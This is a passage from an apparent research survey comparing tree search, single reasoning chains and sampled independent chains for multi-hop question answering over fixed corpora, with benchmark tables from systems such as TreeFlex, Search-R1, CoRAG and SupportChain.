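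Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea over a fixed corpus in *TreeFlex*, using 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. One language model works in two roles. In the first, it reads a short summary of every saved node, chooses one to resume based on those summaries rather than a scoring formula, and writes an instruction. In the second, it sees only the summaries along the path to that node, follows the instruction with the usual search tools, and then saves a new node or proposes an answer. If it proposes an answer, it goes back to the first role and either accepts the answer or returns to any earlier node.

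Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model separately for TreeFlex and for an ordinary chain, with the same retriever and context limit. TreeFlex reached 48.8% accuracy and the chain 41.5%. On questions a chain usually got right, the two were nearly equal, at 92.7% and 90.5%. On questions a chain had failed in all eight attempts, TreeFlex scored 13.4% and the chain 3.9%. This fits the claim that branching helps most when the first direction is likely to be wrong, though TreeFlex also made far more retrieval calls.

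Shorter contexts might explain part of the gain, because a single chain keeps all its failed attempts in context. FoldAgent, a third system, also keeps its context short by working in temporary branches and reporting back, but it can't resume work that it has discarded. It scored 42.8%, six points below TreeFlex. This suggests that the ability to return to saved work is useful in itself, although the two systems also differ in their prompts and tools.

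Li and colleagues then trained seven versions of TreeFlex with different training objectives. Late in training, the versions branched in 44% to 83% of runs, while their test accuracy stayed between 44.2% and 48.8%. The version that branched most scored 46.7%, and the most accurate version branched in 59% of runs. Li and colleagues conclude that how often and where the model branches does not predict its accuracy. Part of TreeFlex's lead may therefore come from features a chain could also have, such as short summaries of past work, a review of the answer before stopping, and more searches per question.

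## The case for a single chain

People who favor a single chain agree that first guesses are often wrong, but they argue that a model can correct them without branching if it reads each result before writing the next query. It can reword a failed query, return to an earlier point in its own text, or drop one lead and try another. A longer chain can then achieve much of what a tree achieves with extra branches, and it needs no outside program to score branches and choose among them.

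On the Varn question, a single chain could recover only if the model detected a problem after retrieving the statement that Otto Brill taught only the violin. It could then search for "Ilse Varn learned botany from", find Clara Denholt, and reach 1884 after five retrieval calls in total, two fewer than the tree made. Since 2022, researchers have tried to make models more likely to detect such problems, at first with prompts and later with training.

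### From prompted chains to trained ones

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi et al., 2022) introduced IRCoT, an early version of the loop. The program first retrieves paragraphs using the question itself. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, the program uses that sentence as the next query, and the model reads the new paragraphs before writing another sentence. The loop ends when the model states an answer or reaches eight steps. In one example, the question is in which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The page about the ride doesn't include the country, but once the model has written that Mack Rides built it, the next query contains the company's name.

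With GPT-3 and BM25, IRCoT found more of the supporting paragraphs than a single search did, by 11.3 points on HotpotQA, 22.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 12.5 on MuSiQue. Answer F1 rose by 7.1, 13.2 and 7.1 points. Trivedi and colleagues put worked examples in the model's prompt but didn't train it. These gains come from searching hop by hop, which a tree also does, so they don't favor a chain over a tree. IRCoT has no separate step for judging whether a search succeeded, and it uses the last sentence the model wrote as the next query.

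*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to search. The model reasons in text and can write a query at any point. The program then pauses it, inserts the top three passages and lets it continue. The chain earns a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. Individual queries get no reward of their own. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in successful chains, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The training update skips the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them. When Jin and colleagues included them in the update, average EM over seven datasets fell from 43.1 to 34.3.

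The table gives their EM scores for Qwen2.5-7B. Every method that searches used the same retriever and the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieval, no training | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 |
| IRCoT, no training | 13.3 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 22.4 |
| Search-o1, no training | 18.7 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 29.6 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 |
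| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 |

Both prompted chains did worse than a single retrieval on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, while the trained chain did much better on all four datasets. Training without search gave much smaller gains, so the model needed both training and search. The model also searched more as training went on. The results were less clear with a three-billion-parameter model. The better of its two trained versions scored 26.4 on Bamboogle, below the 32.0 of the untrained Search-o1, although a gap of seven questions out of 125 could be due to chance.

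Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, used a similar method but trained only on MuSiQue. For each training question, the program samples five chains and gives each a reward r. This is the F1 of its answer or, if F1 is 0, a consolation reward of 0.1 for following the required format. The program then compares each chain with the group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

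Suppose the model writes five chains for the Varn question, all in the right format. Two end with the correct answer, 1884, and three end with 1871. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.46 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so A is about 1.2 for each correct chain and −0.8 for each wrong one. Training makes everything in the correct chains more likely, including any poor steps. A correct chain that began with Brill and later switched to Denholt would still earn the full reward, so a model can learn to recover from mistakes that no one has labeled.

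ReSearch carried over to datasets it had not trained on. The seven-billion-parameter version had a higher EM than IRCoT on HotpotQA (43.5 against 30.3), 2WikiMultihopQA (47.6 against 21.6), MuSiQue (22.3 against 7.0) and Bamboogle (42.4 against 24.8). Part of this lead comes from giving answers in the expected form. With a 32-billion-parameter model, IRCoT's EM on 2WikiMultihopQA was 13.5, but a judge model marked 29.5% of its answers correct. ReSearch still led by about 21 points on the judge model's scores.

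Chen and colleagues also give an example of a model correcting itself within a chain. The question was who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's political party operates. The first search returned passages about a different Martín Ramírez. The model wrote "I made a mistake", added "political party" to the query, and then found the Mexican election and the right winner. Neither the prompt nor the reward specified this kind of self-correction.

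However, the recovery was not entirely sound. The model concluded that Pech belonged to Mexico's Labor Party, but the excerpts Chen and colleagues print from the second search don't mention him. Naming any other Mexican party would have led the model to the same election. A reward for the final answer is the same whether a step was correct or lucky. A single example also doesn't show how often the model recovers.

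### One trained model, run as a chain and as a tree

*Chain-of-Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison. Its system, CoRAG, can answer with one chain, several chains or a tree, using the same trained model, retriever and corpus.

Most question sets contain only questions and answers, so Wang and colleagues first had to create chains to train on:

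1. Llama-3.1-8B writes a sub-query, the retriever returns five passages, and the model writes a short sub-answer or reports that it found nothing relevant. It then writes the next sub-query, for up to five steps.
2. The program samples up to 16 such chains for each question. It ends a chain early if a sub-answer matches the known answer, or if the model already considers the known answer almost certain.
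3. For each chain, the program calculates log P(A | Q, chain), the log of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer A after reading the question Q and the chain. It keeps the chain with the highest value.
4. Wang and colleagues train the model on the kept chains to predict the next sub-query, the sub-answer and the final answer.

If the probability of "1884" were 0.8 after a chain through Denholt and 0.1 after a chain through Brill, the log probabilities would be −0.22 and −2.30, and the program would keep the Denholt chain. Choosing a chain this way requires knowing the correct answer, so the program can't do it on test questions.

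At test time, greedy decoding takes the model's most likely output at each step and produces one chain. Best-of-N samples N chains and keeps the one after which the model is least likely to write "No relevant information found". The breadth-first tree search samples four possible sub-queries at each step and continues each with two rollouts of up to two steps. It averages the likelihood of that same phrase over each sub-query's rollouts and keeps the sub-query with the lowest average.

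The table gives EM. Length is the maximum number of sub-queries in a chain.

| Setting | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same questions, no chain | 55.1 | 50.3 | 40.8 | 17.4 |
| Length 1, greedy | 56.5 | 50.1 | 37.6 | 18.6 |
| Length 6, greedy | 70.6 | 54.4 | 48.0 | 27.7 |
| Length 6, best-of-4 | 71.7 | 55.3 | 51.2 | 28.1 |
| Length 6, tree search | 71.7 | 55.8 | 48.8 | 29.0 |
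| Length 10, best-of-8 | 72.5 | 56.3 | 54.4 | 30.9 |

Lengthening the greedy chain from one sub-query to six added between 4 and 14 points, while replacing the greedy chain with a tree added between 0.8 and 1.4. The tree's lead over the greedy chain is probably real on 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, which have thousands of test questions, but on Bamboogle it amounts to one question. The tree tied with best-of-4 on 2WikiMultihopQA, led it by less than a point on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and trailed it on Bamboogle.

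These results support the chain, but they don't quite prove that length can replace width. A question with three hops usually needs three lookups, so a chain with one sub-query is bound to do badly on MuSiQue. Some of the gain from length therefore comes from completing the hops rather than retrying failed ones. Wang and colleagues credit both effects, describing the retries as "trial-and-error exploration of various query rewriting strategies", but don't measure them separately. They also find that each further step helps less as the chain grows.

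The tree search is also limited, because it keeps only one line of reasoning after each step and can't return to one it has dropped. The penalty does little to rule out a plausible mistake, since a chain through Otto Brill finds passages that seem relevant at every hop. A tree search with a better evaluator, or one that could reopen dropped branches, might have gained more.

CoRAG's chain is not ideal for recovering from errors either, because the input for each new sub-query includes the earlier sub-queries and sub-answers but not the passages used to answer them. On the Varn question, the next step would receive the sub-answer "Tarnholm" without the remark about the violin. A chain that keeps the passages in its input is more likely to catch such an error.

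Wang and colleagues then varied the chain's length and the number of sampled chains, and plotted EM against the average number of tokens per question. For the most efficient settings, those that no other setting beat with fewer tokens, the scores roughly follow the curve

y = a × log(x + b) + c

where y is EM, x is the number of tokens, and a, b and c are constants fitted to each dataset. Once x is much larger than b, each doubling of the tokens adds about the same number of points. If going from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens adds one point, the next point costs another 32,000. The pattern holds up to about 128,000 tokens, though the slope differs between datasets. Sampling more chains helped most on MuSiQue, while a few were enough on 2WikiMultihopQA. The token count includes both what the model reads and what it writes, but leaves out the cost of retrieval.

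They left the tree out of this study because it is "considerably more computationally expensive" than the other two methods. With the settings above, each step of the tree can take about 20 retrievals (four for the candidates and 16 for their rollouts), while each step of the greedy chain takes one.

Two other changes to CoRAG often affected its scores more than tree search did. When GPT-4o wrote the training chains, the greedy chain scored 75.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, 56.6 on HotpotQA, 51.2 on Bamboogle and 28.2 on MuSiQue, beating tree search with the original model on all but MuSiQue. When Wang and colleagues replaced the embedding retriever with BM25, the best-of-4 score dropped from 71.7 to 62.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 28.1 to 23.5 on MuSiQue.

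On KILT, a collection of knowledge tasks that mostly need only one lookup, the tree gave no consistent benefit. It scored slightly below the greedy chain on six of nine tasks, and its largest gain was 0.8 points, on HotpotQA.

CoRAG's scores depend heavily on training. Given three examples and one retrieval, the original Llama model scored 30.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Training it on the datasets' questions and answers raised this to 55.1 without any chain, and training on chains then raised it to 70.6. The untrained model also improved with more tokens, along a similar curve but with much lower scores. Wang and colleagues left trees out of the scaling study, so its results don't show whether the untrained model would have gained more from branching. A larger gain is plausible, since AirRAG's large gains over prompted chains came from models without special training in search.

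### How many more searches pay

A chain can retry only if its budget allows more searches than the question has hops. In *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, McCleary and Ghawaly (2026) tested how much extra searches help. They ran six models as single chains over fixed collections, telling each model how many searches and tokens it had left. A judge model graded the answers, so the scores are not comparable with EM. The table averages their accuracy figures over the six models.

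| Searches allowed | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 17% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 28% |
| No fixed limit | 75% | 34% |

McCleary and Ghawaly conclude that accuracy levels off after about three searches. That fits the HotpotQA average, but accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA rose another six points when they removed the limit. The HotpotQA average also combines different results for different models, and extra searches seem to help only a model that can use them well. When allowed more than three searches, OpenAI's o4-mini, the strongest of the six models on HotpotQA, rose from 86.7% to 92.9%, while Qwen3-14B fell from 69.4% to 64.5%.

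Better retrieval also helped. In a separate test on 467 HotpotQA questions, combining BM25 with an embedding retriever raised average accuracy by 6.4 points over BM25 alone. Adding a re-ranker, a second model that reads the top 100 candidates and picks the best five, brought the total gain to 9.3 points. A re-ranker can recover a passage that the first ranking put too low, as a reworded query can. McCleary and Ghawaly didn't test tree search, and they tested these retrieval changes only on HotpotQA.

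Training can teach a chain to make better use of a larger search budget. In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a chain called AnySearch under limits of one to five searches. At first they told the model its remaining budget at every turn, and later they gave only the total at the start. On Bamboogle, the seven-billion-parameter version answered about 38% of questions correctly with three searches, 40% with five and 42% with eight, although it had never trained with more than five. Search-R1 levelled off at about 37%. With eight searches, the two differ by only about six questions, but Sun and colleagues found similar patterns on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA with other models.

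Telling an untrained model its search budget did not make it as accurate as trained models. With up to five searches, a prompted method that tracks the budget averaged an exact match (EM) score of 22.7 over seven datasets, compared with 39.7 for Search-R1 and 43.1 for AnySearch.

When a chain retrieves also matters. IRCoT retrieves after every sentence, whether or not the model needs a new fact. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, instead estimate the model's uncertainty after each reasoning step, and a small trained program decides whether to search. On MuSiQue, this raised F1 from IRCoT's 65.4 to 71.2 and cut the average number of retrievals from 3.4 to 1.8. That average is below two, and every question has at least two hops, so the model must sometimes have supplied a fact from memory or found two facts in one search. The method also borrows a little from branching,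 since at important steps it samples three alternative continuations and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty.

### When a chain doesn't notice its mistake

The main objection to using a single chain is that it often fails to correct itself. It may repeat a failed query, or keep looking for evidence that supports its first guess. *Explore Before Committing* adds that recovery that waits for a sign of failure starts only after the search has gone wrong, and gives little help in finding another direction.

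Repetition is a problem, but a program can reduce it without building a tree. Wang and colleagues discard any sub-query identical to an earlier one, because the model might otherwise repeat itself endlessly. This doesn't stop the model from generating the same sub-query in slightly different words.

Early mistakes are harder to deal with, especially when nothing signals a failure. In one CoRAG example, the model recovered from a failure that was obvious. The question was which wrestling team Mathew Thomas Rehwoldt belongs to, and the first sub-query, about his profession, returned nothing relevant. The model then searched for his name in the wrestling industry, found that he performs as Aiden English, and used that to find his team, The Vaudevillains.

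Another example, closer to the Varn question, asks for the home country of a poet whose only novel has a protagonist modeled on Thomas Parker Sanborn. CoRAG's sub-queries at first left Sanborn out, and the model settled on Emily Brontë. It later added his name to the query, found George Santayana, and correctly answered Spain. So a chain can abandon a plausible wrong answer without an outside program. But Wang and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and don't report how often a chain recovers this way or keeps the wrong answer.

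Asking a model to review its own progress can raise or lower its accuracy. McCleary and Ghawaly tried this on 2WikiMultihopQA with chains that had already made a plan. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 63.2% for o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before each action, but fell by 1 to 15 points for the other five models. The claim that a chain can backtrack in its own text therefore holds much more for some models than for others.

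TreeFlex, the trained tree that beat a trained chain by 7.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus, is stronger evidence for the critics. Li and colleagues also gave each method eight attempts at each question. The tree answered 66.0% of the questions correctly at least once and the chain 56.0%, so the tree could sometimes answer questions that the chain missed all eight times. The tree was also ahead before reinforcement learning, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on that training.

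### Current models on fixed collections

The strongest recent results for single chains come from *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, November 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on three fixed collections. The model searched, read the results and decided what to do next in one continuous context. Each search call could contain several queries, so the number of queries may be higher than the number of calls in the table.

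| Question set | Questions | Documents | Accuracy | Evidence recall | Search calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 100,000 | 94.9% | 94.5% | 17 |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 232 | 6.1 million | 51.3% | 57.9% | 42 |
| BrowseComp-Plus questions over ClimbMix, a large web collection | 57 | 553 million | 68.4% | 20.4% | 27 |

On BrowseComp-Plus, the chain got about 42 questions wrong, so a tree could add at most five points. BrowseComp-Wikipedia leaves much more room for improvement, and there the chain found little more than half of the relevant documents despite making 42 search calls per question. The low recall on ClimbMix is less worrying because many of its documents repeat the same facts, so the chain doesn't need to find all of them.

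These scores depend a good deal on how the program selects and presents search results. CORE retrieves 300 passages for each query, re-ranks them, and shows the model a short extract from each of the best ten. If a later search returns an extract the model has already seen, the program replaces it with a short reference. The model can also ask for more text from an earlier source. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% and 91.5% on BrowseComp-Plus when two other programs ran the searches over the same passages. The ten-point range across the three programs is wider than TreeFlex's lead over its chain.

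Vuong and colleagues measured the effects of CORE's parts using a 30-billion-parameter model already trained for research tasks. The model answered 4.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without searching and 62.6% with plain embedding retrieval. Re-ranking and short extracts raised this to 70.8%, and removing repeats and letting the model reopen earlier sources raised it to 80.1%. The last two features make it easier for a chain to go back, though Vuong and colleagues don't separate their effects.

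CORE needs no further training, but the models it runs have already been trained extensively. Small models can struggle on these questions even after learning to search. *CAFE* (2026) reports that training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's EM on BrowseComp-Plus only from 4.4 to 7.7. Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model to run a single chain, and it reached 41.5% accuracy on their 150 questions. They used a newer base model and a less strict score than EM, so neither result gives a general limit for small chains.

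Vuong and colleagues compared single chains only with other single chains. TreeFlex compares a tree with a chain on BrowseComp-Plus, but it uses models of 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. No one appears to have published such a comparison for a frontier model on any of these three collections.

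## The case for several independent chains

Tree search usually gives a model several attempts at a question, while a single chain gives it one, so the extra attempts may explain part of a tree's lead. Hu and colleagues, for example, compared four rollouts of their tree with single attempts by chains. People who favor independent chains argue that running the whole chain several times and comparing the final answers gives the same benefit.

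Independent chains need little code beyond the chain itself. They can also run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest one. Monte Carlo tree search is harder to run in parallel because each rollout depends on the rewards from earlier ones.

Even researchers who expect trees to win need independent chains as a control. They can show that the tree structure helps only if the tree beats separate chains that use the same model, prompts, retriever and total budget. Few of the trees described so far have been tested this way, and CoRAG's tree search never scored a full point higher than best-of-4.

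### Counting answers or scoring them

The usual way to combine chains is the majority vote already tried on the Varn question, called self-consistency. The program samples N chains, discards their reasoning, groups the final answers that match, and returns the answer from the largest group. If the chains' answers are a₁ to a_N, this is the answer a with the highest Σ 1[aᵢ = a], where 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if chain i gave answer a and 0 otherwise.

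Best-of-N starts with the same N chains, but an evaluator scores each one and the program returns the answer from the highest-scoring chain. A right answer that only one chain reached can therefore win, which is impossible in a vote unless every chain gives a different answer. But one wrong chain with a high score can also beat seven right ones.

Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. Suppose three independent chains are each right 60% of the time, and the wrong ones all give the same answer. The vote is then right 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). If each chain is right 40% of the time, the vote is right only 35% of the time, and adding chains makes it worse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the right answer can still win the vote when a model is right only 30% of the time, if the wrong answers are scattered. On hard questions,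 the wrong answers are often not scattered. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that, for small models, a vote over 64 samples is less accurate than a single sample on most hard science problems.

### Deciding which answers match

Voting is simple when the answers are numbers, but answers to multi-hop questions are often names, which a model can write in several ways. Suppose five chains are asked for the country where a film director was born, and they return "Philippines", "the Philippines", "Filipino", "Indonesia" and "Indonesia". Indonesia wins if the program counts only exact matches, but the Philippines wins if the program treats the first three as the same answer.

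| Grouping rule | Counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Indonesia 2, the other three 1 each | Indonesia |
| Ignore articles such as "the" | Philippines 2, Indonesia 2, Filipino 1 | Tie |
| Merge aliases as well | Philippines 3, Indonesia 2 | Philippines |

The program also has to choose which wording of the answer to print, since "Filipino" would get an EM of 0 if the reference is "Philippines". *SupportChain* (Gu, 2026) found this substitution among the errors on 2WikiMultihopQA. On one type of question in that dataset, the model had all the evidence 96% of the time, and most of the answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in wording.

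Merging answers too freely causes the opposite problem. Gu's program puts two answers together if all the words of one appear in the other, so "1884" matches "in 1884". One MuSiQue question asked whom a visiting leader met on a certain day. Of the four runs, one answered Mikhail Gorbachev, two answered Pope John Paul II, and one produced a long text that named both without settling on either. Both short answers matched the long text, so the program put all four runs in one group, and the majority vote returned the long text.

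### Merging chains that quote their evidence

SupportChain applies independent chains to retrieval over a fixed corpus. In each run, the model splits the question into single-hop sub-questions. For each one, it retrieves eight passages, copies a sentence that supports its answer, and notes whether the sentence states the answer or only suggests it. In the last step, the model reads five of the passages and the notes from the hops, then writes the final answer.

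A small statistical model then estimates the probability r that the run is right. It uses 16 features, such as whether every hop produced an answer and whether the last hop agrees with the final answer. The program groups runs with matching answers and calculates the support for each group:

S = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…

Suppose two chains on the Varn question go through Otto Brill and answer 1871, with r = 0.3 each, and a third answers 1884 with r = 0.8. The support is 0.51 for 1871 and 0.80 for 1884, so the program returns 1884, although a majority vote would return 1871. But the chains through Brill might look sound, since a passage does call him Ilse Varn's teacher. If they had r = 0.7 each, the support for 1871 would be 0.91 and the program would return the wrong year. Gu acknowledges that the formula overstates the chance of a right answer because it treats the runs as independent.

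Gu tested the method with Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 questions from each dataset, using small corpora of 6,119 to 11,656 passages. The table gives F1 scores. The majority voting scores on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA are calculated from the differences Gu reports. The last row uses the reference answers to pick the best of the three runs.

| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
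| One chain | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 71.5 |
| Three chains, majority vote | 60.8 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 72.2 |
| Three chains, merged by support | 62.6 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 73.4 |
| Three chains, perfect choice | 68.9 | 82.0 | 82.2 | 77.7 |

Two more samples added 1.9 points on average, of which plain voting accounts for about 0.7. The rest came from weighting the runs, which required a model fitted on questions with known answers (100 were enough). When Gu removed the features based on quotations, F1 on MuSiQue hardly changed, but removing the features for completion and agreement lowered it by 1.7 points.

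On MuSiQue, the extra samples raised the number of model calls per question from 5.3 to 16.3. One run used 7,089 tokens, so three would use about 21,000. That is a lot of extra computation for 2.8 points of F1, especially since the single chain already scored 19 points more than the same model reading the results of one search.

Some questions don't need the extra runs. In another version, which varies the planning examples between runs, the program adds runs only while the highest support is below 0.6. It scored 63.2 on MuSiQue with 8.8 calls per question, compared with 63.0 and 16.9 calls when it always made every run.

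### Sampling and its rivals at equal token cost

The broader case for independent chains comes from studies that give every method the same number of tokens. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested seven methods, including having a model criticize and rewrite its answer, debate with copies of itself, or pick the best of its own samples. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters answered 150 questions from each of two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH-500, without retrieval.

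To compare methods at equal token counts, Mirzaei drew 16 chains per question and calculated how accurate a vote among 1 to 16 of them would be, and how many tokens it would take. This gives a curve of accuracy against tokens, and each method's score can be compared with the curve at the number of tokens that method used. On MATH-500, the largest model scored 66.7% when it criticized and rewrote its answer three times, while voting scored 73.0% with the same number of tokens.

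No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method did reliably worse. Only two of those ten results remain significant after a stricter correction for making 36 comparisons. The evidence that the other methods fail to beat voting is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do worse.

Mirzaei also compared voting with best-of-N, in which the model itself picked the best answer, on identical sets of eight samples. Voting was better by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two question sets for the smallest model, and by 5.3 and 17.3 for the middle one. For the largest, the gaps of 2.0 and 1.3 points could be due to chance. That model rarely disagreed with the majority, and when it did and one of the two was right, the majority was right more often. A trained evaluator might do better, as Gu's weighting did.

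The earlier study that Mirzaei set out to check included tree search, which was not among Mirzaei's seven methods. That study, *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024), limited each method to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens, counting both input and output. Its main models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested on 100 questions per dataset. Voting usually won on mathematics and commonsense questions. On HotpotQA, it only matched debate and Reflexion, in which a model reflects on its failures and retries. Prompting each chain to plan first, and then voting, did better. The paper describes no retrieval step for HotpotQA, so its results provide little evidence about searching a corpus.

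Wang and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts only on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Tree of Thoughts has a model propose and score partial solutions. With GPT-4, the tree's top answer was right on 74% of puzzles, compared with 17% for a vote among 100 chains. The tree also stayed ahead at equal budgets, so extra sampling can't always replace a tree.

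The results with GPT-3.5 are less clear. In Wang and colleagues' detailed scores, the tree's top answer was right on 25% of puzzles and the chains' top answer on 4%. The chains lead, by 46% to 35%, only if a puzzle counts as solved when any attempt is right. Wang and colleagues still conclude that the tree lost by a wide margin.

Tree search suits Game of 24 unusually well because a model can often tell whether the remaining numbers can still make 24. When the program chose branches at random, the top answer was never right. Multi-hop questions have no such check. When GPT-4 judged its own answers on HotpotQA, it accepted 99.4% of the right ones but rejected only 2.9% of the wrong ones.

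More recently, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) found little benefit from splitting a budget among separate attempts at multi-hop questions. Tran and Kiela set equal limits on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and two Gemini 2.5 models on FRAMES and on four-hop questions from MuSiQue. Their published prompts contain no retrieved passages, so the models apparently answered from memory.

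In one arrangement, several workers answered independently and a judge picked one answer. When the workers shared a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, they averaged 33.3% accuracy, against 41.8% for a single chain that could use all 1,000. With a limit of 10,000, the workers averaged 42.0% and the single chain 42.6%, but the single chain usually stopped well before the limit. On MuSiQue, Qwen3 used about 1,500 tokens in a single chain and 6,200 across the workers, yet the single chain was more accurate.

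These results suggest that each chain needs enough tokens to finish its reasoning before a second chain is worth running. They are weaker evidence against voting, because Tran and Kiela used a judge that received the final answers without the reasoning behind them. With retrieval, splitting a token budget could do more harm, since each chain also spends tokens on its own passages.

### What whole chains waste

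People who favor trees reply that separate chains repeat work. Eight chains on a three-hop question make 24 retrieval calls, while a tree that runs the first hop once and then branches eight ways makes 17. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the two ways of generating practice runs at equal token and tool budgets, and the tree's advantage on multi-hop questions is largest when the budget is smallest.

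Sharing the first hop saves work only if that hop is right. On the Varn question, a tree that ran only the original first query would send all eight branches through Otto Brill. Separate chains can each word that query differently, which is how one of the three sampled chains found Clara Denholt. Because the corpus is fixed, a program can also store search results and reuse them when a query repeats, though the model still has to read the passages again.

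Another complaint is that each independent chain runs to the end even after it has gone wrong. A tree with a good evaluator could drop Brill after the remark about the violin and skip the two remaining hops. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) describes rules that stop sampling once the majority looks stable, or that set the number of samples for each question in advance. These rules avoid starting unnecessary chains, but they don't stop a bad chain partway through.

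The most serious objection is that the chains often fail in the same way, because they come from the same model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, uses a formula for how many independent votes N attempts are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. If ρ is 0.3, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 3.3. Prompting each attempt to use a different strategy did not work as a remedy in that study.

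Reasoning at length may make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the same models with reasoning mode on and off over five question sets. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. Weighting votes by the model's confidence did not reliably beat a plain majority in any of 280 tests. Gu's weighting beat a plain majority on most datasets, perhaps because it uses signs specific to a retrieval chain, such as a hop that found no answer.

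Gu's runs include a case where all three chains made the same mistake. Asked where Mary's betrothed was born, they correctly identified Joseph but then took his birthplace from a passage about Jefferson Davis, answering Fairview, Kentucky, instead of Nazareth. All four runs in SupportChain's full version were wrong on 27.7% of MuSiQue questions, and on 52.4% of those with four hops. Agreement is still informative, since F1 was 81 when all four runs agreed and 51 when they didn't.

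A tree draws its candidates from the same model, so they can share errors too. It may still help, because the program can require different candidates at the hop where the error occurs. Gu tried something similar by having the model list up to three answers at each hop, which lowered F1 on MuSiQue by 2.0 points compared with the single chain. A version with a trained scorer and backtracking scored 0.7 points below the single chain, a difference that could be due to chance. Sampling the whole chain two more times raised F1 by 2.8 points. However, the candidates at each hop came from the same search results, so the branches covered different readings of the passages but no reworded queries.

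## The case for branching in training and answering with one chain

Trees and independent chains both take more computation than a single chain, and the program has to choose among their answers without knowing which is right. Training questions come with reference answers, so the program can check the answer each branch reached. It also generates the branches only once, instead of every time someone asks a question. Some researchers therefore use branching only to produce training material, and let the trained model answer new questions in a single chain.

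Search-R1 and CoRAG also learn from sampled attempts, but each is a separate chain. The case for using a tree in training depends on whether the model learns better from branching attempts than from separate ones.

### Copying the path a tree found

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of this approach with GPT-3.5 in *Zero-Shot Multi-Hop Question Answering via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. Their program, MZQA, ran 20 rounds of Monte Carlo tree search over possible sub-questions, using BM25 as the retriever. The model judged how useful each finished line of reasoning was. They ran MZQA on 100 questions from each of three datasets, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write the sub-questions on the winning paths. This is behavioral cloning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded decisions without repeating the search that produced them.

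The table compares the tree with its clone on 500 other questions per dataset.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, F1 | 62.3 | 68.1 | 32.8 |
| Clone, F1 | 59.6 | 69.0 | 30.9 |
| Tree search, model calls per question | 171.9 | 139.4 | 161.5 |
| Clone, model calls per question | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The clone did nearly as well as the tree search with less than a tenth of the model calls. Not counting the fine-tuning, it saves enough calls over about 110 new questions to make up for those used to search the 100 training questions. On each of the other two datasets, the clone trained on 2WikiMultihopQA did slightly better than the clone trained on that dataset, so it had probably learned a general way of splitting questions.

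The experiment is weaker evidence that the tree was necessary. Lee and colleagues don't report how the untrained model does in a single chain with the same prompts. Cloning IRCoT's plain chains, which involve no tree, also raised F1 by 1 to 2 points on each dataset. Cloning paths from LATS, another Monte Carlo tree search, lowered F1 by 6 to 17 points, perhaps because LATS requires a rigid output format.

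*PATHFINDER* (Maram, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2025) also uses the tree only to write training examples, but it checks them much more strictly. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model runs 12 rollouts per training question, alternating between thoughts and sub-questions. At each fork, it writes two versions of a thought or three of a sub-question. A finished chain gets a reward of 1 if its answer contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Every chain with a reward of 1 is a candidate for training.

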